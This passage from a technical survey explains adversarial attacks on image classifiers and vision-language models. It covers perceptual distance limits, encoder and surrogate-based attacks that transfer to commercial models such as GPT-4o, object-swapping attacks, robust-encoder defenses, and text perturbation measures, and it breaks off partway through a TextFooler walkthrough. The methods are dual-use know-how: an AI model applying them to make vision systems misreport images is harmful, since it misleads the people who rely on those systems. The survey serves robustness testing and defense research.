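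LPA reduced the accuracy of the classifier in these experiments to 39.6% at best when self-bounded and to 2.4% when bounded by AlexNet. The distance limit was 0.25 for self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for AlexNet-bounded attacks, because AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large. The difference in accuracy may be smaller for other classifiers, since this one was probably trained on self-bounded attacks.

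A self-bounded limit also permits different images for each model, even when it is set to the same number. If two models score 40% and 50% at a self-bounded limit of 0.25, their scores are not comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use AlexNet to measure distance in all their comparisons between classifiers.

A self-bounded limit, which restricts distance in the tested VLM's own vision encoder, can exclude the errors that a tester is looking for. For example, a strict limit on distance in Qwen3-VL's encoder would probably reject the dog photograph that the model described as a cat. DreamSim has a related problem because some of its features come from CLIP. If the tested VLM also uses a CLIP encoder, a DreamSim limit is partly self-bounded.

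### Warping the image

Another way to keep an image close to its seed is to restrict the kind of change. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Each pixel in the new image has a flow vector that gives the position in the seed from which the pixel takes its colour. If that position falls between pixels, the colour is a weighted average of the four nearest ones.

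Suppose a pixel with value 0.9 lies beside one with value 0.1, and its flow vector points 0.3 of a pixel towards the darker one. Its new value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The edge has moved by only 0.3 of a pixel, but the pixel's value has changed by 0.24, or about 61 of the 255 steps.

The search minimises the attack loss plus τ times a smoothness penalty, with τ = 0.05. The penalty adds up the differences between the flow vectors of neighbouring pixels, so it discourages bending but not uniform movement. For example, if the whole picture moves five pixels to the left, all the vectors are equal and the penalty is zero. On thumbnail photographs, the attack made two classifiers give a chosen wrong label in about 99% of cases.

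*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the smoothness penalty with a hard limit on the flow vectors. This restricts how far pixels can move but lets neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, which can make edges ragged. Warping may make straight lines wavy, and averaging between pixels blurs fine detail such as small print, but warped images have little of the speckle typical of pixel attacks. In a localisation task, the warp can move the object, so the tester has to move the ground-truth box to match.

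### Changing colour

A colour-distance limit restricts how far each pixel's colour may move in a space such as CIELAB. It allows large changes in red, green and blue values if the distance formula rates them as hard to see. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* builds the perturbation directly in CIELAB, so the search can use an ordinary L2 constraint with little extra computation. A second constraint limits changes in smooth areas, where coloured specks would stand out.

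According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the CIEDE2000 attack by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, can also transfer better to other models and make classifiers more confident in the wrong label, without making the perturbation more noticeable.

*Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs in the CIELAB colour space to make them harder to turn into fake videos. In a comparison of six methods, its images had the lowest SSIM (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). The paper argues that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people hardly notice. The LPIPS result is consistent with this, but confirming it would require tests with human viewers.

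Some attacks recolour the whole picture consistently, for example by turning every patch of one green into a slightly different green. Edges and shapes stay in place, and the typical flaw is an unnatural tint rather than specks. In a study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 75% of the changes made by such an attack at its largest limit.

### Directing changes to texture or fine detail

A tester can also decide by hand how much a change should count in each part of the picture. In *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021) sort pixels into smooth areas, edges and textures, and give each group a weight. Among images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label, they then look for the one with the smallest weighted L2 distance from the original. As in the two-value example, where J was diagonal,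 each pixel has one fixed sensitivity, so the calculation needs no conjugate gradients.

These attacks use only the classifier's top label. They start from a picture of the wrong class and gradually move it towards the seed. If the search stops early, a faint trace of the starting picture remains. Weighting the distance makes this trace less visible, mainly by moving changes out of smooth areas. After 12,000 queries to a ResNet-50, one attack had an SSIM of 0.83 with the weighted distance and 0.66 with plain L2, at nearly the same PSNR (29.6 and 29.3 dB). With a different attack, weighting raised SSIM from 0.55 to 0.80 but lowered PSNR from 27.0 to 25.1 dB, because it changed the pixels more while keeping local patterns closer to the original.

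Frequency methods split a picture into coarse structure and fine detail. The simplest wavelet replaces two neighbouring values with their average and their difference. For example, 0.50 and 0.54 become 0.52 and 0.04. Raising the difference to 0.10 changes the original values to 0.47 and 0.57 but leaves the average unchanged. An attack that restricts the averages but not the differences therefore keeps the picture's broad shading. However, it adds fine grain, and much of the attack's effect may disappear when a VLM's software shrinks the image.

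JPEG attacks limit how much they change the wave patterns within small blocks of the picture, so they tend to leave ripples and block edges. Other methods suppress fine detail in the perturbation. TESSER, one of the attacks tested in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), smooths it with a Gaussian filter. Smooth perturbations have less grain but can leave soft blotches in plain areas.

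### Editing a latent code

Generative models can represent an image as a latent code, a compact set of numbers that a decoder turns into an image. An attack can change this code and decode it into a new image. DiffAttack does this with a diffusion model, and other methods change the features inside an image generator or an autoencoder.

A limit on the code restricts how much its numbers can change, but the decoder determines how those changes affect the picture. Two code changes of equal size can have very different visible effects, just as two pixel changes of equal size can have different LPIPS distances. Most decoders also don't reproduce the seed photograph exactly, even from an unchanged code, so the tester should measure distance from the photograph itself rather than its reconstruction.

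The images may contain no noise. Their artefacts are redrawn details, such as different lettering on a sign or a changed texture on a wall. Such edits may leave an image's class label correct but change the right answer to a detailed question about it. These attacks are also slow. Dai and colleagues estimate that running a diffusion model inside the search takes about ten times as long as the basic attack.

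### Hard limits, penalties and distances reported afterwards

A hard limit applies to every image that a search returns. Clipping enforces a hard limit, and so does the final projection in LPA. A penalty makes large distances less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, the warping attack by Xiao and colleagues can still return a strongly bent image if that lowers the attack loss enough. Reporting the distance afterwards has no effect on the search. Saving an image can change its distance slightly because the file rounds each colour value, so testers should check a hard limit on the saved file.

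*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* presents a method that looks for the smallest distance at which each image causes an error, measured with CIEDE2000, LPIPS or a pixel norm. The usual approach is to fix a limit and look for an error within it. If the search for the smallest distances works well, the tester can use them to estimate the success rate at any limit.

Dai and colleagues combine a hard limit, a penalty and distances reported afterwards. They ran seven attacks on image classifiers with a hard L∞ limit of 16/255, then reported nine measures of image quality. Although the limit was the same for all seven, average LPIPS ranged from 0.155 to 0.343. They then added a penalty on the largest change to any colour value. Each step becomes

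δ ← clip( δ + α(u − v) ),

where u is the direction that the original attack would take and v is a correction that builds up on values far from their originals. The strength of the penalty sets a maximum for the total size of v.

For MI-FGSM, a version of PGD that also uses the directions of earlier steps, the penalty reduced LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198. The average success rate over eight classifiers, including the surrogate, rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. In most cases the largest change still reached 16/255, so the penalty did not lower the quantity it was supposed to limit. Dai and colleagues think the penalty reduces the number of values exactly at the limit, which would explain the cleaner images.

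The following distances come from *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks VLMs. The papers may use different versions of LPIPS, so small differences between their distances mean little.

| Images | Restriction during the search | Mean LPIPS | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
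| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | L∞ 8/255 | 0.067 | SSIM 0.892 |
| *RAID* | L∞ 8/255 | 0.09 | SSIM 0.85 |
| *RAID* | L∞ 16/255 | 0.24 | SSIM 0.63 |
| *RAID* | L∞ 32/255 | 0.40 | SSIM 0.47 |
| Dai and colleagues, PGD | L∞ 16/255 | 0.155 | MS-SSIM 0.953 |
| Dai and colleagues, MI-FGSM | L∞ 16/255 | 0.289 | MS-SSIM 0.923 |
| Dai and colleagues, MI-FGSM with penalty | L∞ 16/255 plus penalty | 0.198 | MS-SSIM 0.953 |
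| *Anti-I2V* | changes made in CIELAB | 0.200 | PSNR 32.2 dB |

Reporting an average distance does not limit how much any one image changes. In *RAID*, the LPIPS distances at 8/255 have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so some images changed far more than the mean suggests. A hard LPIPS limit would have excluded those images.

The VLM paper compares its perturbations' mean LPIPS of 0.067 with the scores for two harmless changes: 0.006 for saving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. LPIPS also responds to small shifts that viewers may not notice, so a perturbation that scores about the same as the crop may be easier to see. The paper says that some of its perturbations can be seen on close inspection.

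Reporting several measures helps, but they can disagree. *The Power of Decaying Steps* varied the step size of an attack under a hard L∞ limit and reported seven measures. Larger steps improved PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and L2, but worsened the average L∞ distance and the Fréchet distance between the collections of real and altered images. If only one measure had been reported, larger steps could have looked better or worse depending on which one it was.

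Comparing attacks at the same hard limit can also mislead, because a weak attack may score well on image quality while causing few errors. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, PGD had the lowest LPIPS at 16/255 but a success rate of only 32%. Stronger attacks reached that rate with a smaller limit and, on most measures, less distortion than PGD. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, they also compared attacks at a success rate of about 63%. TESSER had an LPIPS of 0.162, while OPS with the penalty added had 0.042. OPS is a strong attack that averages gradients over many altered copies of the image. Dai and colleagues did not ask people to judge any of these images.

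Two attacks with equal success rates may succeed on different images. If one succeeds only on photographs that need small changes, its average distance will be low for that reason alone. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore also compares LPIPS and DISTS distances between settings using only the images on which the attack succeeded under both.

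## Image tests of vision-language models

Most image tests of VLMs limit a pixel norm, usually L∞ at 8/255 or 16/255, instead of a perceptual distance. Testers search for an image that changes the words of the answer, the features inside the tested model, or the features of another model. This choice determines what access they need, how long the search takes and which models the images will fool.

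### Three objectives

Write δ for the change to the seed x, t for the text and y for the correct answer. The most direct objective makes the correct answer improbable:

maximise −log P(y | x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Schlarmann and Hein used an objective of this kind in 2023 in one of the early attacks on VLMs. The attack requires the weights of the whole VLM and a known correct answer. Every step has to backpropagate through a language model with billions of parameters, and a perturbation computed for one question may not work for another.

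The second objective ignores the answer and moves the vision encoder's features away from those of the seed. If f(x) stands for the encoder's patch features, the search solves

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The tester needs only the encoder's weights, not a question or a correct answer. The search has to start slightly away from the seed, as in the attacks on distance measures.

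A tester who cannot see inside the target at all can work on surrogates. With K surrogate models, each with an image encoder f_k and a text encoder g_k, a targeted search solves

maximise Σₖ cos( f_k(x + δ), g_k(target text) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The search can also use the features of a target image instead of the target text. Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried both versions in 2023, with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, as surrogates. The search never queries the target model, but it succeeds only if that model responds to the altered image much as the surrogates do.

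Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, compared how much computation the first two objectives need on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder. They scored captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. TextVQA is a set of questions about writing in photographs. APGD is a self-adjusting version of PGD.

| Attack | Part of the model used | COCO captions (CIDEr) | TextVQA accuracy | Hours for COCO |
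|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 37.1% | 1.3 |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1% | 25.5 |
| Schlarmann and Hein's ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 0.0% | 41.9 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1% | 8.5 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | Encoder | 5.5 | 9.4% | 5.3 |

The hours for the whole-model attacks are estimates scaled up from a smaller sample. Mei and colleagues describe their attack as about eight times faster than the ensemble, based on the 50-step version. With 100 steps, it is about five times faster. The ensemble was still the stronger attack, most clearly on TextVQA, where it reduced accuracy to zero.

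### One encoder, several tasks

In LLaVA and similar models, the vision encoder doesn't receive the question, so it produces the same features whether the user asks for a caption, a category or the colour of a wall. A perturbation that changes those features can therefore affect all three tasks.

The disturbance also has to get through the projection layer. If that layer is a matrix W, a feature change Δ becomes WΔ, and

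‖WΔ‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δ‖,

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value, is the least factor by which W stretches any change. With W = diag(2, 0.5), for example, a feature change of length 1 alters the language model's input by at least 0.5. The bound is useful only if σ_min is above zero, and it covers only linear projections, while many VLMs use a small multi-layer network. It also doesn't show that the answer changes, only that the language model's input does.

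CLIP classifies images with its class token, a single summary vector, while LLaVA reads CLIP's patch features. Mei and colleagues show under simplifying assumptions that an attack on the summary vector disturbs the patch features by at most about 3/√n times as much as it disturbs the summary vector, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that factor is 0.19. In their experiment at 4/255, attacking the summary vector left LLaVA with a CIDEr of 25.5, and attacking the patch features left it with 7.1. The formula for comparing features mattered even more, since the patch attack left a CIDEr of 39.6 when it used Euclidean distance instead of the cosine.

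They then ran the patch attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B, another open VLM, using 500 images per dataset and 100 steps of PGD. The table gives averages over the three models. Flickr30k is a second set of captioned photographs, and POPE is a set of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image.

| Task | Score | Untouched | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
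| COCO captions | CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k captions | CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA | Accuracy | 33.3% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| VQA v2 | Accuracy | 66.2% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| POPE | F1 | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

Image changes limited to 2/255, which most people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey missed, made captions almost useless but reduced VQA v2 accuracy by less than half. A model can guess many VQA v2 answers from the question alone, and the researchers found that LLaVA's output drew more on the instruction when answering questions (average attention 0.47) than when writing captions (0.35). A small drop in question-answering accuracy can therefore mean that the model was hardly using the picture. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with a blank image.

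### Perturbations that transfer to commercial models

An encoder attack is much weaker when the target model has a different encoder. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on CLIP and gave the perturbed images to Qwen-VL, whose CIDEr score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, looked for the reason by comparing which parts of a picture different models rely on. They took the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of patches in both models' sets by the number in either set. For LLaVA and a CLIP encoder of the type it contains, the result was 0.112. Two random sets of 20% would give 0.04/0.36 = 0.111, so the encoder's most important patches barely help predict LLaVA's. The overlap was 0.223 when they instead chose the patches that best matched a written caption of the picture.

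Their method, GDA, therefore directs the perturbation with a caption. GPT-4o describes the seed in a short sentence, and a relevance map M marks the pixels that link the picture to that sentence. Each pixel gets its own limit,

ε(i, j) = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε · M(i, j) / M̄,

where M̄ is the average relevance and r = 0.2. With ε = 8/255, an irrelevant pixel may change by 1.6 steps, a pixel of average relevance by 8 and one of twice the average by 14.4. The search then moves the image's features away from the caption, from the seed's features, and from the features of the patches that match each noun phrase.

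The published limit of 8/255 is an average, so individual pixels can exceed it. When the researchers gave every pixel the same limit, the success rate on three open models was 6 to 8 percentage points lower. Some of GDA's advantage may come from allowing larger changes in the places that matter, rather than from choosing those places well.

A judge model compared each original picture with the caption that the target model had written for the perturbed version. An attack succeeded if the judge model classified the caption as one that could not reasonably describe the original. With one CLIP surrogate, GDA succeeded on 55.4% of Flickr30k photographs for LLaVA, 41.2% for InternVL3 and 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's encoder is of the same type as this surrogate. Success rates against LLaVA were lower with other surrogates: 36.6% with a smaller CLIP, 34.2% with SigLIP, which is also trained on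 captions, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which is trained without them.

The GDA attack on commercial models used three CLIP surrogates at once and randomly varied the image during the search. It succeeded on 80.0% of photographs for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. VT-Attack, an earlier attack on encoders, reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% when given the same additions. GPT-5.4 was no harder to mislead than the older GPT-4o. These rates do not show that commercial models are weaker than LLaVA, because the attack on LLaVA used only one surrogate.

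### Replacing one object

It is easier to make a model give any wrong caption than a specific wrong one. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make VLMs mistake one object for another without changing the rest of the description, so that a model shown a dog in a garden would describe a cat in the same garden.

Patch features are poorly suited to this because each patch of a vision encoder absorbs information from the rest of the picture. *V-Attack* instead uses value vectors, which the encoder's last attention block computes before it mixes information between patches. These vectors match local content more closely. In one picture, the best match with the word "horse" had a cosine similarity of 0.33 for value vectors and 0.25 for patch features.

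The attack first finds the patches whose value vectors match the name of the original object. A patch qualifies if its similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest in the picture. Over those patches i and all surrogates k, the search then solves

maximise Σₖ Σᵢ [ cos(vᵢ, target word) − cos(vᵢ, original word) ].

The experiment used 300 COCO photographs. GPT-4o named a prominent object in each, proposed a replacement from the same broad category, and wrote three questions about the original object without naming it. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and the attack ran for 200 steps on three CLIP surrogates. According to the supplement to *V-Attack*, an answer scored 1 if it mentioned only the new object, 0 if it mentioned only the original, and 0.5 otherwise.

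| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |

The two attacks by Zhao, Pang and colleagues scored at most 0.045 on GPT-4o in the same test, so attack methods have improved greatly since 2023. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, were not clearly safer. In one case, o3 generated a plan to identify an animal from its biological features, but misidentified the dog as a cat after analysing the picture for 12 seconds.

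Using several surrogates helped on every target except LLaVA. With only the CLIP encoder that LLaVA contains, caption scores were 0.554 for LLaVA, 0.283 for InternVL and 0.210 for DeepSeek-VL. With three other CLIP models, the scores were 0.504, 0.536 and 0.560 respectively. JPEG compression and a slight blur did not remove the effect. LLaVA's caption score was 0.517 after compression and 0.417 after the blur, compared with 0.504 without either.

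### Changes to a few pixels or frequencies

A limit on the number of changed pixels permits large changes in a small area. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed only pixels on two thin diagonal lines that form an X. The lines cover about 880 pixels, or 1.76% of a 224×224 image, and their position does not depend on what the picture shows. The search for pixel values ran for 200 steps on a CLIP-type surrogate model. It combined a classification loss with terms that pull the image towards wrong descriptions and away from correct ones, and it penalised abrupt changes along the lines.

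On 300 COCO photographs, OpenAI's CLIP fell from 93% to 40.67% accuracy at naming the main object, and an OpenCLIP model fell from 97% to 30%. The researchers then gave the images to six VLMs and used GPT-4 to score the output. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 78.6 to 46.4 for captions and from 68.0 to 47.5 for questions. OpenFlamingo's fell from 70.2 to 11.6 for captions and from 45.0 to 14.3 for questions. One version of BLIP-2 lost 16 points on captions and 34 on questions. One image can therefore disrupt several tasks, though to different degrees.

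Frequency attacks instead alter wave patterns across the whole picture. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) attacked VLMs without using gradients or a surrogate model. In each round, they made several versions of an image with different changes to its middle frequencies, had the VLM caption each one and kept the version whose caption was least similar to the original caption. They measured similarity with CLIP's text encoder and stopped when it fell below a threshold or after a set number of rounds.

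They also asked VLMs to rate how likely a picture was to be a real photograph, from 0 to 10, and changed the picture's high frequencies to push the rating across the middle of the scale. Both searches need many queries because the model must answer for every candidate image. They tested Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and BLIP models. In their captioning examples, the new captions tend to be shorter and less detailed, but may still be correct.

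### What counts as a success

The reported success rate depends on how success is defined. Suppose a VLM describes a photograph as "A dog lies on stone steps" and the tester wants it to describe a cat instead. Four possible captions of the perturbed copy would count as follows.

| New caption | Output changed | Answer wrong | Target named | *V-Attack* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog rests on some steps | yes | no | no | 0 |
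| An empty flight of steps | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| A dog and a cat on steps | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| A cat lies on stone steps | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The same four captions give a success rate of 100%, 75% or 50%, depending on what counts as success, and a mean score of 0.5. If the cat must completely replace the dog, the rate is 25%. The Qwen3-VL test, in which the dog on the steps became a cat, used an even stricter three-part rule.

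Nie and colleagues call their mean score a success rate, but different results can produce the same mean. GPT-5's 0.534 for captions could mean that 53.4% of the captions named only the target and the rest were unaffected, or that 6.8% named only the target and the rest scored 0.5. For Claude 4, the share of captions naming only the target could be anywhere from zero to 26.3%. A correct answer can also get half a mark if it uses a different word for the original object. This cannot happen often, because the weakest older attack scored only 0.028 on GPT-4o's captions.

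A wrong answer is evidence of an attack's effect only if the model answered correctly before the attack. Zhang, Bai and colleagues define success in question answering as turning a correct answer into an incorrect one, so unaltered images should have a success rate of zero. But on TextVQA they report rates of 51.2% for LLaVA and 19.4% for GPT-4o on unaltered images, so the figures evidently include questions the models already got wrong. GDA's rates of 64.2% and 43.0% are therefore increases of 13.0 and 23.6 percentage points over unaltered images. If the models still got those questions wrong under attack, GDA made about 27% of LLaVA's correct answers and 29% of GPT-4o's incorrect.

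In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of 100 perturbed chest X-rays from four diagnostic categories. The paper gives no error rate for the unperturbed X-rays, and the task is hard enough that this rate could be high.

Automatic judges add some uncertainty. On 100 captions of attacked images, four judge models agreed with one another about 90% of the time on average, and all four agreed on 82 captions. Judges that agree can still make the same mistake, and the researchers did not compare their judgments with people's on a large scale. CIDEr needs no judge, but its score also falls when a correct caption uses unusual words.

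### Limits of 8/255 and 16/255

The table extends the earlier calculations for 8/255 to other limits and sets them beside the results of Redgrave and Czajka's survey.

| Limit | Lowest PSNR | SSIM, noise on flat grey | Viewers who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 0.94 | a minority |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.79 | a majority |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | more than 80% |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 0.19 | not tested |

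A result at 16/255 is weak evidence about changes that people cannot see, although an attack need not use its whole limit everywhere and textured areas mask some of the noise. *V-Attack* kept most of its effect at a smaller limit. In captioning tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, halving the limit to 8/255 lowered its average score from 0.471 to 0.352 on LLaVA, from 0.424 to 0.315 on InternVL and from 0.421 to 0.292 on DeepSeek-VL.

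The choice of surrogates can matter more than the limit. In a comparison of limits, apparently using GDA's default single surrogate, success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini were no more than about 20% at 16/255. With three surrogates and random image variation, success rates were 80.0% against GPT-4o and 66.8% against Gemini at the smaller limit of 8/255.

All of these papers use the word "imperceptible", but the strength of their evidence for it varies. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report six measures of image quality, including an average SSIM of 0.916 and an average LPIPS of 0.037. GDA scores best of eight attacks on three of the six. This is the most thorough evidence among these tests, but it consists of averages from formulas, which have the weaknesses described earlier. GDA's uneven limits also allow a PSNR below 30.1 dB. It could fall to 27.9 dB if half the pixels had a limit of 14.4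 steps and the other half 1.6.

*V-Attack* provides example pictures and two average pixel norms, 0.074 for L1 and 0.079 for L2. These norms are hard to interpret because the paper seems to scale them in some way other than averaging over colour values, which could not give a result above the pixel limit of 16/255, or 0.063. Its supplement reports that when the noise was obvious, GPT-4o sometimes gave the wrong answer but added that the image might be AI-generated. The main results in *VEAttack* rely on the pixel limit alone to show that the changes are hard to see, although a limit of 2/255 is strong evidence of this.

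The changes made by *XSPA*, however, are probably noticeable. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural images looked on a four-point scale, and the average fell from 3.65 for untouched photographs to between 2.71 and 2.89 for those with *XSPA*'s lines. The attacks they compared it with, which add shadows or change the lighting, scored lower still, at 1.78 to 2.32. These ratings came from a model, but in *SCOOTER*, when GPT-4o rejected most of an attack's images, people could usually tell that the images had been altered.

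PSNR would not reveal the problem. The paper gives the final perturbation size as 0.154. If that is the typical change on the lines, with colour values from 0 to 1, it equals about 39 of the 255 steps. The PSNR of the whole picture would still be about 33.8 dB, because 98% of the pixels are unchanged.

### Robust vision encoders

Many attacks work through the vision encoder, so one defense is to replace it with an encoder trained on perturbed images. Two such encoders come from FARE, the training method behind R-CLIP, and TeCoA, an older adversarial training method for CLIP. Mei and colleagues put both encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked them with a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the limit used to train them. They also tested perturbations made for one encoder on the others. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

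| Encoder in LLaVA | Untouched | Perturbed on CLIP | Perturbed on TeCoA | Perturbed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

The robust encoders produced worse captions for unaltered images, with scores falling by 27 points for TeCoA and 13 for FARE. The attacked score of 92.2 is higher than the unaltered score of 88.3 because the attacked scores come from a sample of 500 images and the unaltered scores from the full set. Perturbations made on the original CLIP had almost no effect on either encoder.

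FARE and TeCoA are about equally robust to attack, counting the worst result in each row. When perturbations were computed on the encoder being tested, FARE scored 48.6 and TeCoA 25.3, but perturbations computed on TeCoA reduced FARE to 25.1. The search on FARE had missed these much more damaging changes, so 48.6 overstated its robustness. FARE's advantage is its better captions for untouched images. An attack through the whole model might lower both scores further, as the ensemble did with the original CLIP.

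Robust encoders were also better surrogates. At 16/255, perturbations made on CLIP lowered the CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 55.2, while perturbations made on the robust encoder FARE lowered it to 8.9. For mPLUG-Owl2, the scores were 132.3 on clean images, 124.9 with CLIP as the surrogate and 88.0 with FARE. For Qwen-VL, they were 138.5, 131.2 and 101.4.

Mei and colleagues' explanation is that small noise specific to one network is enough to disturb CLIP but has little effect on other encoders. FARE resists such noise, so the search has to alter features that other encoders also depend on. Consistent with this, perturbations made on FARE changed CLIP's features greatly, while those made on CLIP hardly changed FARE's. A tester without access to a VLM's own encoder may therefore learn more from a robust surrogate than from a standard one, and anyone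 who releases a robust encoder as a defence also gives attackers a better surrogate.

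## Limiting changes to text, alone and together with images

A tester can change a pixel by 1 step in 255, but the smallest edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Questions about images are also short, averaging 6.2 words in VQA v2 (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026, *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*). Replacing one word therefore changes about 16% of an average question, and the answer may depend on that word.

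Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that text has no clear counterpart to an indistinguishable change in an image. Lookalike characters come closest. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "o" look the same in most fonts but have different character codes, so a model can receive different tokens. For all other edits, a tester has to choose what should stay close to the original: spelling, appearance, meaning or fluency.

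### Measures for text

Edit distance compares spelling. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, which lies between 0 and 1. To find it by hand, fill in a grid in which each cell holds the number of edits between the first letters of one word and the first letters of the other. For "two" and "ten", the grid is

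| | – | t | e | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| w | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| o | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally above to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ. The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2.

To compare appearance, a tester can draw both texts in the same font and measure the distance between the images, for example with SSIM. Replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" then gives a distance near zero, although the edit distance is 1. This method works best for swaps that keep the text the same width, because an extra letter near the start of a line shifts all the letters after it.

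For meaning, many testers use the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, calculated in the same way as for images. BERTScore instead compares tokens, using vectors that depend on the surrounding words. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text:

- R = (1/|t|) Σ_a max_b cos(a, b), averaged over the tokens a of the seed t,
- P = (1/|t′|) Σ_b max_a cos(a, b), averaged over the tokens b of the edited text t′,
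- F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an edit changes one of eight tokens, the old and new tokens have a cosine of 0.8, and the other seven match perfectly. Then F = 7.8/8 = 0.975. In a text of 20 tokens, the same edit would give 0.99, so changing a decisive word lowers the score less in a longer text.

Entailment models estimate the probability that one statement follows from another. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, run such a model in both directions and keep the lower probability:

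min( P(t entails t′), P(t′ entails t) ).

They measure fluency with a language model. If L(t) is the model's average surprise per token, the shift is L(t′) − L(t). Their limit of 0.3 on this shift allows perplexity, which is e^L, to rise by about 35%.

### Four changes to one question

The example question, "Are there two dogs on the left?", has 31 characters. The edit distances in the table are exact. The other columns show what we would expect based on how each measure works, and particular models may behave differently.

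| Change | Edits | Normalised | Embedding cosine and BERTScore | Two-way entailment | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs → dgos (typo) | 2 | 2/31 = 0.065 | depends on whether the model recognises the typo | depends on the same | falls |
| dogs → canines (synonym) | 6 | 6/34 = 0.176 | high | fairly high | falls slightly |
| two → ten (number) | 2 | 2/31 = 0.065 | often high | low | changes little |
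| left → right (side) | 4 | 4/32 = 0.125 | often high | low | changes little |

The typo and the synonym keep the correct answer, while the other two edits can reverse it. Edit distance can't separate the two groups, because any limit loose enough to accept the synonym "canines" accepts all four edits. A limit on likelihood is most likely to reject the typo, even though it is harmless. Measuring rendered appearance doesn't help either, because all four edits are plainly visible.

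Entailment is the best suited to catching the changed number and side, but it needs statements, so the tester first has to rewrite the question as "There are two dogs on the left". The tester has to check entailment in both directions, because if "two" means "at least two", ten dogs on the left entail two, but two do not entail ten. Checking both directions can also count against replacing "dogs" with "canines", because a wolf is a canine but not a dog.

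None of these measures depends on the picture. If the picture shows two dogs on each side, the answer is "yes" whether the question says "left" or "right".

### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, attacks text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. For a model that answers "yes" or "no", the search would run as follows.

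1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the full question, 0.40 without "dogs", 0.55 without "left" and 0.70 without "two". The search then starts with "dogs".
2. Find substitutes. It looks up the nearest words in an embedding trained to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary word embeddings often place "left" and "right" close together because the two words occur in similar contexts.
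3. Check similarity. It discards substitutes whose word or sentence embeddings are too far from the originals, as well as those that are a different part of speech.
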